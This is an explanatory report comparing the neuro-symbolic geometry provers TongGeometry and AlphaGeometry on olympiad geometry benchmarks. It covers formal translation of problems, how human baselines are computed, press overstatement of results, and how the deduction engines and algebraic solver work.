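# TongGeometry and AlphaGeometry compared on International Mathematical Olympiad geometry

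## The two systems and the reported result

TongGeometry and AlphaGeometry are computer programs that prove plane geometry theorems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly competition for the world's strongest school-age mathematicians. Google DeepMind published AlphaGeometry in January 2024. A team from the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence and Peking University published TongGeometry in *Nature Machine Intelligence* on 26 January 2026, and reported that it had solved all 30 problems in a benchmark on which AlphaGeometry had solved 25. Both programs are "neuro-symbolic", meaning that a language model trained on a very large number of examples makes suggestions, and a separate component does the proving with geometry rules that people wrote in advance.

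### What an olympiad geometry problem asks for

Contestants at the IMO get six problems over two sessions of four and a half hours each. A complete solution earns seven points, so the maximum is 42. The problems come from algebra, number theory, combinatorics and geometry. Typically two of the six are geometry, according to *AlphaGeometry*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the system (Trinh and Luong, 2024).

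A geometry problem describes a figure and states something about it. For example, it might describe a triangle, its inscribed circle, and a few points where lines cross, then state that four of those points lie on one circle or that two angles add up to 180 degrees. The contestant has to prove the statement from the description and known theorems, and measuring an accurate drawing does not count as proof.

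A theorem from school shows where the difficulty lies. It states that if sides AB and AC of a triangle ABC are equal, then the angles at B and C are equal. The problem gives little to work with, only one triangle and one pair of equal sides. Drawing a line from A to the midpoint of BC, called D, divides the triangle into two smaller ones, ABD and ACD. AB equals AC by assumption, BD equals DC because D is the midpoint, and both triangles share the side AD. Two triangles with three matching sides are congruent (identical in shape and size), so the angle at B equals the angle at C.

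D is an auxiliary construction, which is a point, line or circle that does not appear in the problem statement and is added to make a proof possible. The school theorem can also be proved without one, but many olympiad problems are harder to solve without one. The right addition can be very hard to find, even when the proof that follows from it is short, because the plane contains infinitely many points and the rules of deduction do not indicate which to add.

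Researchers have worked on this since 1959, according to *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced AlphaGeometry. Earlier programs relied on templates written by hand. For example, when two equal segments OA and OB meet at a right angle, one template extends AO beyond O to a new point as far from O as A is. Such templates capture only the part of a trained contestant's skill that somebody managed to write down as a rule. AlphaGeometry and TongGeometry replace them with a language model that has learned from examples which additions tend to help.

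### The loop the systems share

Somebody must first translate the problem from ordinary language into a formal geometry language, a notation with a small fixed vocabulary. Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) use the school theorem above as their example in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*. Its premises become `triangle a b c; a b = a c`. The goal follows a question mark and is written `eqangle b a b c c b c a`, which means that the angle between the lines BA and BC equals the angle between CB and CA.

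People have mostly done this translation by hand, which Chervonyi and colleagues call a major weakness of AlphaGeometry and similar systems. Using Gemini, Google's general-purpose language model, they obtained formal versions of 33 out of 44 olympiad problems that their notation can express. TongGeometry's developers also list the gap between the language of the problem and the program's input as a limitation of their system. So "solved an olympiad problem" means that the system solved the problem after it had been translated, which is help that human contestants don't get.

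The program's deduction engine then applies its geometry rules to the premises, adds whatever follows to its list of known facts, and repeats the process with the longer list until nothing new appears. In AlphaGeometry this usually takes between a few seconds and a few minutes on ordinary processors. If the goal is on the list by then, the proof is complete without an auxiliary construction. Trinh and colleagues found that AlphaGeometry's engine could solve 14 of the 30 benchmark problems this way.

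If the engine hasn't derived the goal, the language model adds a line in the formal language describing a new point. The engine then runs again, and the two alternate until they find a proof or reach a preset limit. In Trinh and colleagues' example of the school theorem, one addition is enough: "D as the midpoint of BC". From it the engine derives that BD equals DC and that B, D and C lie on one line, and then completes the proof. In practice the programs try many candidate additions in parallel, since most don't lead to a proof. With the language model's constructions, AlphaGeometry proved another 11 of the 30 problems, bringing its total to 25.

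The engine makes every inference in the proof, so a poor suggestion from the language model wastes computing time but does not introduce a false step. This was much of the attraction in early 2024, when general chatbots failed badly at the same task. When Trinh and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write full proofs in ordinary language, it solved none of the 30 problems.

Olympiad proofs are far longer than the school example. AlphaGeometry's solution to Problem 3 of the 2015 olympiad adds three points and takes 109 logical steps. Problem 4 of 2024 allows a comparison, because both teams have shown how their systems solved it. The problem starts from a triangle ABC with an inscribed circle centred at I, and asks for a proof that two particular angles add up to 180 degrees. AlphaGeometry2, the second version of Google DeepMind's system, added a point E on the line BI so that AEB is a right angle.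 This creates several pairs of similar triangles, which the proof relies on. In Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner who helped to mark the solutions, called the construction "non-obvious" and beyond what he had thought was the state of the art. TongGeometry's developers give a proof that uses a different point, which lies on the line AI at the same distance from I as A, but on the opposite side.

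### Teams and dates

Trieu Trinh, Yuhuai Wu, Quoc Le, He He and Thang Luong published AlphaGeometry in *Nature* on 17 January 2024, in a collaboration between Google DeepMind and New York University's computer science department. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of the 30 benchmark problems, compared with ten for the best previous program and, by the authors' estimate, 25.9 for the average gold medallist. Trinh and Luong announced at the same time that they were releasing the code and the model, which allowed other groups to test the system and build on it.

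AlphaGeometry2 debuted at the July 2024 olympiad. After people had translated all six problems by hand, Google DeepMind ran it with AlphaProof, a separate system for the non-geometry problems. AlphaGeometry2 solved Problem 4 within 19 seconds of receiving the translation. Together, the two systems scored 28 points, one below the gold medal threshold. The AlphaGeometry2 paper followed in February 2025, and a journal version by Chervonyi and colleagues came out in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* that October.

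Chi Zhang and seven colleagues posted a preprint on TongGeometry in December 2024, before journal review, after what they describe as a two-year collaboration between the Beijing institute and Peking University. The journal version is *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026). "Proposing" refers to the system's other use, generating new problems. Its developers submitted ten of these to competitions in China and the United States.

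The perfect score that newspapers reported in January 2026 was already more than a year old. Chervonyi and colleagues had listed it in their February 2025 paper, next to AlphaGeometry2's score on the same benchmark, also 30 out of 30. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that in July 2026 an AI model from the Chinese company RedNote became the first to earn full marks on a whole olympiad.

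### The claim in the press

Holly Chik covered the journal article for the *South China Morning Post*, in a story that Peking University reposted as *Chinese AI goes next level in geometry at a top US maths Olympiad* (2026). She reported the developers' claim that TongGeometry had outperformed its US competitors at olympiad geometry while "taking less than half the time" and using simpler equipment. TongGeometry had solved all 30 problems within 38 minutes on a machine with 32 processor cores and one Nvidia RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. AlphaGeometry had needed 246 cores and four Nvidia V100 cards to finish within 90 minutes. "Less than half the time" compares the 38 minutes with the 90, and the 38 minutes is the time for the slowest single problem, not for the whole set.

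The story's plural "competitors" is misleading, because all its figures for rivals belong to the first AlphaGeometry, the system of January 2024. The comparison leaves out AlphaGeometry2, which had matched the score of 30 almost a year before the journal article came out. The story's one other head-to-head result also uses the first AlphaGeometry, which solved only three of the ten problems that TongGeometry's developers had submitted to competitions. TongGeometry had an advantage on those ten, since it generated them and its developers selected them.

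The headline causes some confusion about where the 30 problems come from. They are from the International Mathematical Olympiad, from 2000 to 2022, not from a US competition. TongGeometry supplied problems to an American event, the US Ersatz Math Olympiad, but did not compete in it. Its developers submitted six problems, and two made the shortlist. They also sent four to a Beijing competition, which used one in its exam.

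China Daily went further on 28 January 2026, crediting TongGeometry with solving "all International Mathematical Olympiad geometry problems from 2000 onward". But the benchmark contains only problems that AlphaGeometry's formal language could express, which excludes geometric inequalities, for example. Scientific American's *Google's AI Can Beat the Smartest High Schoolers in Math* had pointed out this limit a year earlier, noting that teams in India and China had reached gold-medal level on a smaller subset of the olympiad's geometry.

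The researchers were more careful. In journal passages quoted in Peking University's repost, they call TongGeometry the first automated system to beat the average gold medallist "on this benchmark", and add that they "do not claim TongGeometry surpasses an average IMO gold medallist in geometry generally". The caveat matters because the first AlphaGeometry, which had looked level with the medallists on 30 problems, fell far behind them on a larger set. When Chervonyi and colleagues widened the test to all IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, written as 50 items, the average gold medallist scored 40.9 and the first AlphaGeometry scored 27. Their table has no TongGeometry score for the larger set.

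Even the limited claim to be first is open to doubt. In the same table, AlphaGeometry combined with Wu's method, an older technique that turns geometry into algebra, is listed as solving 27 of the 30 problems. That is also above 25.9, and the combination appeared earlier in 2024 than TongGeometry's preprint.

Zhang and colleagues used more modest wording in the abstract of the published TongGeometry paper than in the preprint's, changing "outperforming gold medalists for the first time" to "outperforming average top human competitors on this specific dataset". The technical details of TongGeometry in the following sections come from the December 2024 preprint, and the published version may differ. For the journal article, this report relies on the abstract and on passages quoted in the press.

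## The test problems

The 30 problems in the headline comparison form a benchmark called IMO-AG-30. AlphaGeometry's developers, Trinh and colleagues, created it because existing collections of olympiad problems for theorem-proving programs left out geometry. They went through the geometry problems set at the IMO since 2000 and translated those they could into a notation based on older interactive geometry software.

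### What the benchmark contains and what it leaves out

The benchmark has 30 items but only 28 olympiad problems, according to *imo_ag_30*, a list that the Huawei research centre LMCRC publishes with its rebuilt version of AlphaGeometry's engine. Two of the problems, from 2002 and 2008, had more than one conclusion to prove. The original software accepted only one goal at a time, so the translators split each of these problems into two items. Problem 1 of 2008 asks for a proof that six points lie on one circle, which the formal language states for four points at a time. AlphaGeometry received a point for that problem even though it proved only one half.

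The items run from 2000 to 2022, though the olympiads of 2001 and 2006 supply none. Chervonyi and colleagues list 45 geometry problems from the olympiads of 2000 to 2024. Of these, 42 date from 2022 or earlier, and IMO-AG-30 contains 28 of the 42, or two thirds. The test therefore does not cover all olympiad geometry since 2000, although the TongGeometry preprint describes it as "the past 23 years of IMO geometry problems". Trinh and colleagues put the coverage at 75%, but they exclude combinatorial geometry (problems about counting or arranging points and lines) from the total.

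Some of the 14 missing problems don't fit the language. In Problem 1 of 2006, contestants must prove that one segment is at least as long as another, and the language cannot express inequalities. In Problem 4 of 2009, they must find an angle, so there is no finished statement to prove.

Three others, from 2005, 2007 and 2013, seem to fit. LMCRC suggests that the translators may have dropped them because the figures are overdetermined, meaning that the problem imposes more conditions than a point-by-point construction can satisfy. Problem 3 of 2013, for example, starts with a triangle, constructs three further points from it, and supposes that the centre of the circle through those points lies on the circle through the triangle's corners. This is true only for certain triangles, so a program that starts by placing the corners arbitrarily will almost always produce a figure that breaks the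 condition. The translator could avoid this by starting from a right-angled triangle, but the problem asks for a proof that the triangle is right-angled.

For their larger test set, IMO-AG-50, Chervonyi and colleagues wrote the 45 problems as 50 items, again splitting some in two.

### One problem, line by line

Problem 1 of the 2000 olympiad begins with two circles that cross at M and N. A line touches the first circle at A and the second at B, and M is closer to this line than N is. The line through M parallel to AB meets the first circle again at C and the second again at D. Lines AC and BD meet at E, lines AN and CD meet at P, and lines BN and CD meet at Q. Contestants must prove that EP equals EQ.

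Ecosyste.ms, an online catalogue of open-source software, reproduces the instructions that Google DeepMind released with AlphaGeometry's code, including its translation of this problem:

| Formal language | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `a b = segment a b` | Place two points, A and B. |
| `g1 = on_tline g1 a a b` | G1 is on the line through A perpendicular to AB. |
| `g2 = on_tline g2 b b a` | G2 is on the line through B perpendicular to AB. |
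| `m = on_circle m g1 a, on_circle m g2 b` | M is on the circle centred at G1 through A, and on the circle centred at G2 through B. |
| `n = on_circle n g1 a, on_circle n g2 b` | N is on the same two circles. |
| `c = on_pline c m a b, on_circle c g1 a` | C is on the line through M parallel to AB, and on the first circle. |
| `d = on_pline d m a b, on_circle d g2 b` | D is on that same parallel, and on the second circle. |
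| `e = on_line e a c, on_line e b d` | E is where AC meets BD. |
| `p = on_line p a n, on_line p c d` | P is where AN meets CD. |
| `q = on_line q b n, on_line q c d` | Q is where BN meets CD. |
| `? cong e p e q` | Prove that EP = EQ. |

The olympiad problem starts with two circles and then draws a line touching both, whereas the formal translation starts with the two points of contact and builds the circles from them. This construction uses the circles' centres, G1 and G2, which are not in the olympiad problem. The translation also replaces "touches" with a right angle between the line and the radius, a school theorem that the contestant would have to recall.

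This helps the program a little, because the translation in effect supplies two auxiliary points. A contestant who wanted the centres would have to draw them, though few olympiad contestants would find that hard. AlphaGeometry's engine solves the problem without any auxiliary construction, and its printed proof lists the two right angles and the equal radii among its premises.

The translation also gives M and N identical definitions, which omits the condition that M is closer to AB. The omission is harmless here, because EP equals EQ whichever of the two crossing points is called M.

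### What the translator decides

In *Newclid*, the paper on the rebuilt engine, Sicca, Xia and colleagues (2024) say that a human translator gives AlphaGeometry a list of constructions and a goal. The program then runs without help. Most constructions add facts to the engine's starting list. For example, if the translator writes that D is the incentre of triangle ABC (the centre of its inscribed circle), this adds the equal angles that place D on the bisectors of the triangle's angles.

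An excentre, the centre of a circle that touches one side of the triangle and the extensions of the other two, adds the same facts to the list as the incentre. In the program, the two points differ only in the coordinates used to draw the diagram. So the diagram is also part of the problem, and in rare cases the engine takes a fact directly from a numerical check of it.

There are often several ways to write the same goal. Problem 4 of 2024 asks for a proof that angles KIL and YPX add up to 180 degrees. Chervonyi and colleagues extended their language to handle such sums. Zhang and colleagues did not need a sum, because TongGeometry uses "full angles", which measure the turn from one line to another and treat half a turn as zero. With full angles, the goal is to prove that angle KIL equals angle XPY.

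In other cases the rewritten goal is weaker than the original. Problem 1 of 2004 requires a proof that a point P lies between B and C, but the translation requires only that P lie on the line through B and C, possibly outside the segment, as Trinh and colleagues note. The translation also includes the condition that a point O is the midpoint of BC. AlphaGeometry's proof did not use this condition, so the developers credit the system with discovering a more general theorem. That theorem generalises the translated problem, but it does not guarantee that P lies between B and C, as the original problem requires.

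A translator may give away part of the solution. Zhang and colleagues note that olympiad problems are difficult partly because their writers often hide a simple construction behind a set of constraints. A translator who turns the constraints back into a construction has done some of the contestant's work before the program starts. Chervonyi and colleagues add that translation often means reformulating the problem and calls for "significant background knowledge and problem-solving skills on its own".

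When Gemini did the translating, it received several dozen hand-made translations as examples, then produced five translations of each new problem and combined them into a final version. It made almost no mistakes on the easier problems. Trinh and colleagues wrote the translations for IMO-AG-30 themselves.

### What the languages can express

AlphaGeometry's language has nine predicates, which are fixed types of statement about points. A translator can use them to write that two segments are equal, that two lines are perpendicular or parallel, that three points lie on a line or four on a circle, that two angles or two ratios are equal, and that an angle or ratio has a given value. Chervonyi and colleagues found that this language covers 66% of olympiad geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, or 33 of their 50 problems. AlphaGeometry2's language covers 88%, or 44 problems.

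The first language has some surprisingly elementary gaps. Sicca and colleagues point out that AlphaGeometry could not be asked for the third angle of a triangle given the other two, because the language had no way to ask for a value, even though the algebra module could easily calculate it. AlphaGeometry also could not use Pythagoras' theorem. They describe the system as overfitted to olympiad problems, since any contestant at that level can do both.

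AlphaGeometry2 has two predicates for questions that ask for an angle or a ratio, and three more for linear equations. For example, `distseq a b c d e f 1 1 -1` means AB + CD − EF = 0, where the last three numbers are the multipliers for the three lengths. A second predicate does the same for angles, and a third uses logarithms of lengths, which turns products into sums.

In some olympiad problems, a point X moves along a line or circle, and the solver must prove that something else stays fixed. AlphaGeometry2's language has new notation for these problems. For example, `? coll a * * : X` means "prove that A stays on one fixed line while X moves", where each asterisk stands for an unnamed fixed point. The language has 11 statement types of this kind, including ones for a circle that always passes through a fixed point and an angle that never changes.

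The last major change concerns overdetermined figures like the one from 2013. The original AlphaGeometry language allows at most two conditions per point, so each point is free, on a line or circle, or at an intersection of two of these. AlphaGeometry2 allows three or more. An example in the preprint by Chervonyi and colleagues is a triangle whose incentre I satisfies IA = 2IB. The bisectors already fix I, so the extra condition restricts the triangle, and there is no general method for placing the four points one after another.

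The program therefore has to find coordinates that satisfy all the conditions together. It starts from rough positions, shifts every point a little at a time to reduce the total error, and passes the best results to a numerical equation solver. If an attempt fails, the program starts again from new positions. The method produced diagrams for 43 of the 44 items within an hour.

The formal language still can't express six of the problems, which Chervonyi and colleagues attribute to inequalities and to figures with a variable number of points. Problem 6 of 2020, for instance, is about a set of *n* points, where *n* can be any whole number above 1, but the language requires a name for every point. Elsewhere in the paper, they say the language also can't handle solid geometry or nonlinear equations.

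### MO-TG-225 and the double translation

Zhang and colleagues assembled a second benchmark for TongGeometry, MO-TG-225, from a wider range of olympiads. Its 225 problems include well-known results such as the Euler line theorem, which states that three of a triangle's centres lie on one line. Trinh and colleagues had also tested AlphaGeometry on 231 problems that earlier researchers had collected from textbooks, regional olympiads and famous theorems. But Zhang and colleagues report results only for IMO-AG-30 and MO-TG-225.

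The preprint describes the 225 problems as "selected from our pool of 196 examples", but that pool is smaller than the benchmark. The developers may have split some problems into several items, as happened with IMO-AG-30, but this is a guess. It could also be a drafting error, since the caption of the results table gives the same benchmark a different name, MO-AG-225.

TongGeometry's developers also used those 196 problems to guide the generation of its training data. Zhang and colleagues state that no MO-TG-225 problem appears in that data. Even so, the benchmark is more closely related to TongGeometry's training data than to AlphaGeometry's, which was generated without such a guide.

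The two systems use different formal languages, so each worked from its own version of every problem. For IMO-AG-30, Zhang and colleagues converted AlphaGeometry's translations into TongGeometry's language. For MO-TG-225, they wrote the problems in TongGeometry's language and then converted them for AlphaGeometry. The general-purpose chatbots in the same test received the original competition wording.

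A comparison is fair only if both programs get equally helpful versions of each problem. As the problem from 2000 shows, a translation can give a program extra points to work with, and a conversion between languages could add or remove such points. Zhang and colleagues made both sets of conversions, and any clumsiness in AlphaGeometry's versions of MO-TG-225 would have put AlphaGeometry at a disadvantage. This risk is smaller on IMO-AG-30, because AlphaGeometry's own developers wrote its translations.

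### The human averages

The averages for human contestants come from marks awarded at the olympiads. A machine scores one for a solved problem and zero otherwise, so Trinh and colleagues divided the human marks by seven, the maximum for a problem, to put them on the same scale. A contestant with four marks out of seven therefore counts as having solved 0.57 of a problem. Adding the averages for each problem gives a total out of 30.

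The next table shows the totals Zhang and colleagues list for IMO-AG-30, converted back into an average mark per problem, and the figures Chervonyi and colleagues give for IMO-AG-50. Contestants who miss a medal but solve at least one problem completely receive an honourable mention.

| Group | IMO-AG-30 | Average mark out of 7 | IMO-AG-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honourable mention | 14.3 | 3.3 | – |
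| All contestants | 15.2 | 3.5 | – |
| Bronze medallists | 19.3 | 4.5 | 27.1 |
| Silver medallists | 22.9 | 5.3 | 33.9 |
| Gold medallists | 25.9 | 6.0 | 40.9 |

The average gold medallist's score of 25.9 includes partial credit, so it is not a count of problems solved. A contestant who earned six of the seven marks on every problem would score 25.7 without completing a single solution. The programs receive credit only for complete solutions. If the humans were scored the same way, their totals would either stay the same or fall, so the method favours the humans in this respect.

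Most of the other differences favour the programs. Besides getting a translation, they can spend their full time limit on each problem, whereas contestants must divide each session among three problems, usually not all geometry, and write out every proof by hand. Trinh and colleagues call the comparison "only an approximate comparison with humans on classical geometry".

The averages also combine different people, because each olympiad has its own gold medallists and none of them sat all 30 problems. These medallists won their medals partly because of their marks on these same problems. Where the benchmark splits a problem into two items, contestants received one mark for the whole problem. The human figure is therefore approximate, and the gap between AlphaGeometry's 25 and the gold medallists' 25.9 is too small to mean much.

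IMO-AG-50 adds 20 problems to IMO-AG-30, some left out by the first AlphaGeometry's developers and others set since 2022. The added problems were harder for contestants on average. Subtracting one column from the other gives gold medallists an average of 15.0 on these 20, or 75%, compared with 86% on the original 30. Bronze medallists' average fell much further, from 64% to 39%. Later work has adopted the larger set and its human baseline. For example, *Achieving Olympia-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2026) measures a newer system against the same 50 problems and the same gold-medallist average of 40.9.

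## The deduction engines

The deduction engines of AlphaGeometry and TongGeometry are both based on a deductive database for geometry that Shang-Ching Chou, Xiao-Shan Gao and Jing-Zhong Zhang published in 2000. AlphaGeometry's developers added an equation solver to it. TongGeometry's developers redesigned the database and left the solver out, yet their engine proves more problems on its own than AlphaGeometry's.

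### Facts, rules and full angles

A deductive database (DD) starts with a list of facts and a fixed set of rules. A fact is a predicate applied to particular points. For example, `cyclic a b c d` means that A, B, C and D lie on one circle. A rule is a theorem with placeholders instead of points, in the form "if these facts hold, then so does this one". Trinh and colleagues write this as Q(x) ← P₁(x), …, Pₖ(x), where P₁ to Pₖ are the conditions, Q is the conclusion and x stands for the points. No conclusion contains an "or", so the program never has to split a proof into cases. Chou and colleagues supplied 75 rules.

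Many of the rules concern angles. With ordinary angles, a rule about four points P, Q, R and S on a circle needs two cases. Angles PRQ and PSQ are equal if R and S are on the same side of PQ, but they add up to 180 degrees if R and S are on opposite sides. Full angles cover both cases with one equation. The full angle ∠[l, m] is the anticlockwise turn from line l to line m, with half a turn counted as zero, so ∠[RP, RQ] = ∠[SP, SQ] whatever the order of the four points. Two lines are parallel exactly when the full angle between them is zero.

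A good example is the result olympiad contestants call Reim's theorem. Two circles cross at P and Q. A line through P meets the first circle again at A and the second at B, and a line through Q meets the first circle again at C and the second at D. The goal is to prove that AC is parallel to BD.

| No. | Fact | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, C, P and Q lie on one circle | Premise |
| 2 | B, D, P and Q lie on one circle | Premise |
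| 3 | A, P and B lie on one line | Premise |
| 4 | C, Q and D lie on one line | Premise |
| 5 | ∠[AC, AP] = ∠[QC, QP] | Circle rule, from 1 |
| 6 | ∠[BD, BP] = ∠[QD, QP] | Circle rule, from 2 |
| 7 | ∠[AC, AB] = ∠[CD, PQ] | From 5, since AP is the line AB and QC is the line CD |
| 8 | ∠[BD, AB] = ∠[CD, PQ] | From 6, for the same reason |
| 9 | ∠[AC, AB] = ∠[BD, AB] | From 7 and 8 |
| 10 | AC is parallel to BD | From 9 |

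A program reaches fact 10 less directly. In each round, it goes through the rules and looks for points that satisfy all of a rule's conditions, a step called matching. The circle rule matches A, C, P and Q in several ways, so the first round also produces ∠[CA, CQ] = ∠[PA, PQ], which this proof doesn't need. Some rules also require three points not to lie on a line. The engines check such conditions numerically, using a diagram's coordinates (Duan, Liang and colleagues, 2025, *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*).

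A figure with a fixed number of points allows only a limited number of facts, so eventually a round of deduction adds nothing new. Researchers call the complete list of facts the deduction closure. If the goal is not in the closure, more computing time will not help, and the program needs another rule or another point.

### Tracing back a proof

When the engine adds a fact, it records which earlier facts the rule used. To extract the proof, the program starts at fact 10 and follows these records back to the four premises, leaving out everything else it derived.

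The same fact can often be derived in several ways, and a poor choice of derivation can bring in auxiliary points that the proof doesn't need. AlphaGeometry looks for the smallest set of supporting facts. If the engine has derived a = b, b = c, c = d and a = d, for instance, it justifies the last equality directly instead of going through b and c. For points on a line or circle, finding the smallest set can take too long, so the program uses an approximation. After a successful search, it also removes groups of auxiliary points and reruns the engine to check whether the proof still works without them.

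AlphaGeometry's engine can infer more than its rule file lists. The engine stores facts in a graph where equal quantities share a node, so it needs no separate rule for "if a = b and b = c, then a = c". Sicca and colleagues also found rules hard-coded in the program that are not in the file.

### AlphaGeometry's equation solver

Facts 7 to 9 in the example come only from adding and subtracting angles. A database can do this only if somebody has written a rule for each pattern, and longer calculations soon need patterns that no rule covers. AlphaGeometry's algebraic reasoning module (AR) treats the task as a system of linear equations instead.

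AR gives each line a direction. The direction s(AB) is the angle between line AB and the horizontal axis, again ignoring multiples of 180 degrees. The equality ∠ABC = ∠XYZ then becomes s(AB) − s(BC) = s(XY) − s(YZ). In the example, fact 7 becomes s(AC) − s(AB) = s(CD) − s(PQ), and fact 8 is the same with BD in place of AC. After moving everything to the left-hand side, the engine enters the multipliers in a matrix, with one row per equation and one column per line:

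| | s(AB) | s(CD) | s(PQ) | s(AC) | s(BD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact 7 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fact 8 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fact 7 minus fact 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The last row means s(AC) − s(BD) = 0, so the two lines are parallel. Gaussian elimination does this subtraction systematically, combining rows until each equation expresses one unknown in terms of the others. AR then searches the result for equal unknowns and for pairs of unknowns with equal differences, which it can translate back into geometric facts.

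Trinh and colleagues give the example equations a − b = b − c, d − c = a − d and b − c = c − e. The first means that a + c = 2b and the second that a + c = 2d, so 2b = 2d. If the letters are lengths, it follows that b = d. If they are directions, multiples of 180 degrees count as zero, so the lines with directions b and d could also be perpendicular. Something else, such as the diagram, has to rule that case out.

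The engine also turns ratios into linear equations by taking logarithms, so AB:CD = EF:GH becomes log(AB) − log(CD) = log(EF) − log(GH). Equations for distances are linear too, with the positions of points along a line as the unknowns. Pythagoras' theorem does not fit this scheme because it adds squares of lengths.

AR also needs a traceback, which looks for the smallest whole-number combination of the original rows that gives the new equation. In the example, this is fact 7 minus fact 8, so the proof cites those two facts.

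The database and AR take turns. If the database derives that AB is parallel to CD, AR receives a new row with 1 in the column for AB and −1 in the column for CD. Any equalities that AR derives go back to the database as new facts, and this continues until neither adds anything. Trinh and colleagues report that the older deductive database solved seven of the 30 problems in IMO-AG-30 on its own, and 14 with AR.

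### What TongGeometry's proofs reveal

Zhang and colleagues disclose little about TongGeometry's engine. They describe it as a redesigned and optimised deductive database that reasons forwards from the premises and traces dependencies backwards. They call AlphaGeometry's engine "both redundant and suboptimal" but do not specify which parts. The most informative evidence is the two proofs they print for Problem 4 of 2024, where each line gives a fact and the facts it depends on.

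The names `contri` and `simtri` stand for congruent and similar triangles, `cong` for equal segments, `eqratio` for equal ratios and `eqangle` for equal full angles. AlphaGeometry's `coll` and `cyclic` list points that share a line or a circle, whereas TongGeometry's `eqline` and `eqcircle` mean that two lines or two circles are the same. For example, one line of the proof establishes that the circle through C, P and Y is also the circle through P, Y and Z.

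The first proof ends with this line:

`[33] eqangle (KIL, XPY) because eqangle (AIK, PYX)[31], eqangle (AIL, PXY)[32]`

As a full angle, KIL is the difference between AIL and AIK, and XPY is the difference between PXY and PYX. Line 33 therefore subtracts the equality in line 31 from the one in line 32, which is the kind of step that AlphaGeometry uses AR for. So although TongGeometry has no AR, it does some algebra with angles, presumably through rules for common patterns. It seems to lack a general equation solver.

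The number in brackets after a fact refers to the line that established it. Many facts are marked 0, and not all of them are premises. For example, the proof uses the equality of angles FEe and PBX, where E and F are the points at which the inscribed circle touches AC and AB, and e is the point opposite E on that circle. Both angles are half the triangle's angle at A, but the printed proof omits the several steps needed to show this. The 0 seems to mark whatever the engine had derived before the first numbered line, so the printed proofs show only some of the rules the engine used.

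The preprint does not list the engine's rules or explain how the engine matches them to points. It also gives no running times for the engine alone. In December 2025, a month before the journal article appeared, Duan and colleagues wrote that TongGeometry's technical details "remain unavailable".

The Chinese technology company ByteDance redesigned TongGeometry as Seed-Geometry. According to *Seed-Prover* (2025), the company's report on the system, TongGeometry's engine was written in Python, and a new version in C++, a language that usually runs much faster, was about 100 times as fast. An engine without AR may be weaker on problems that ask for a value instead of a proof. The problems that AlphaGeometry2 solved and Seed-Geometry did not, such as Problem 4 of 2009, are of this kind, and ByteDance's developers suggest that AlphaGeometry2's algebraic engine could account for the difference.

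### How AlphaGeometry2's engine became faster

AlphaGeometry2, by contrast, relies more on AR. Chervonyi and colleagues removed the explicit rules about angles and distances, including those for parallel and perpendicular lines, because AR makes the same deductions automatically. They aimed to keep the engine about as strong as before, and most of their changes made it faster.

The first engine tried each rule on all combinations of points. In the worst case, the number of steps needed to find similar triangles grew with the eighth power of the number of points, reaching about 26 billion for a figure with 20 points. The new engine has a separate search designed for each essential rule.

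To find similar triangles, the engine goes through every set of three points once, which for twenty points means only 1,140 triangles. It stores each triangle under a label that describes its shape, a technique called hashing. Triangles with the same label are similar, so the engine doesn't have to compare every pair.

The engine uses the same idea to find four points on a circle. For each segment AB and each other point X, it stores X under the segment and the full angle ∠AXB. When two points are stored under the same segment and angle, they lie on a circle with A and B.

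To label an angle or length, AR reduces it to a standard expression using the equations already established. Two labels match only when those equations prove the quantities equal, so quantities that only happen to measure the same in the diagram can't produce a false similarity.

Finally, the developers rewrote the Gaussian elimination in C++. They tested the old and new engines on 25 olympiad problems that neither can solve without auxiliary constructions, which forces each engine to compute the full closure. They ran the test 50 times on a 64-core processor. The average time fell from about 1,180 seconds to 3.4 seconds, making the new engine about 340 times faster.

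These times appear to cover the whole set of 25 problems, which would make the average about 47 seconds per problem for the old engine and 0.14 seconds for the new one. Duan and colleagues measured a similar average for the old engine on IMO-AG-30, 42.77 seconds.

Other groups have since built fast engines too. Yuclid, an open-source engine described in *Aristotle* (2025), is up to 500 times as fast as the engine in the first AlphaGeometry. It first uses the diagram to find rules whose conditions and conclusions are numerically true, and skips the rest.

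A faster engine with the same rules deduces the same facts from a given diagram. The extra speed lets the system test more auxiliary constructions within a time limit and generate more training data.

### Two names for one point

One of AlphaGeometry2's changes did make the engine more powerful. In the first AlphaGeometry, points with different names had to be in different places, which ruled out a useful technique. Suppose that lines a and b cross at X, and the goal is to prove that X lies on a circle ω. It may be easier to start with a point on the circle, where the circle rule supplies equal angles, and prove that it lies on b. AlphaGeometry2 can do this in four steps:

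1. The language model proposes a new point X′, where line a meets ω.
2. The engine proves that X′ lies on b.
3. X and X′ both lie on a and b, and two different lines cross only once, so X and X′ are the same point.
4. X′ lies on ω by construction, so X does too.

A new predicate, `overlap`, records that two names refer to the same point, so any fact about one applies to the other. Chervonyi and colleagues consider this feature crucial for hard problems. Duan and colleagues' engine also has it.

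TongGeometry's two proofs for Problem 4 of 2024 use a related technique. They add the same point Z but define it differently. The first proof extends AI by its own length to reach Z, then shows that Z lies on two particular lines. The second defines Z as the intersection of those lines, then shows that I is the midpoint of AZ. When a system adds a point itself, it can use whichever definition is more convenient, so the point needs only one name. The first AlphaGeometry's restriction matters when the point is part of the problem and already has a fixed definition. The TongGeometry preprint does not say whether its engine accepts two names for one point.

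### What the engines solve alone

The next table shows how many problems each engine solves without any auxiliary constructions.

| Engine | IMO-AG-30 | IMO-AG-50 | MO-TG-225 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry (DD+AR) | 14 | 14 | 74 |
| AlphaGeometry2 (DD+AR) | 15 | 16 | – |
| TongGeometry (DD) | 18 | – | 101 |

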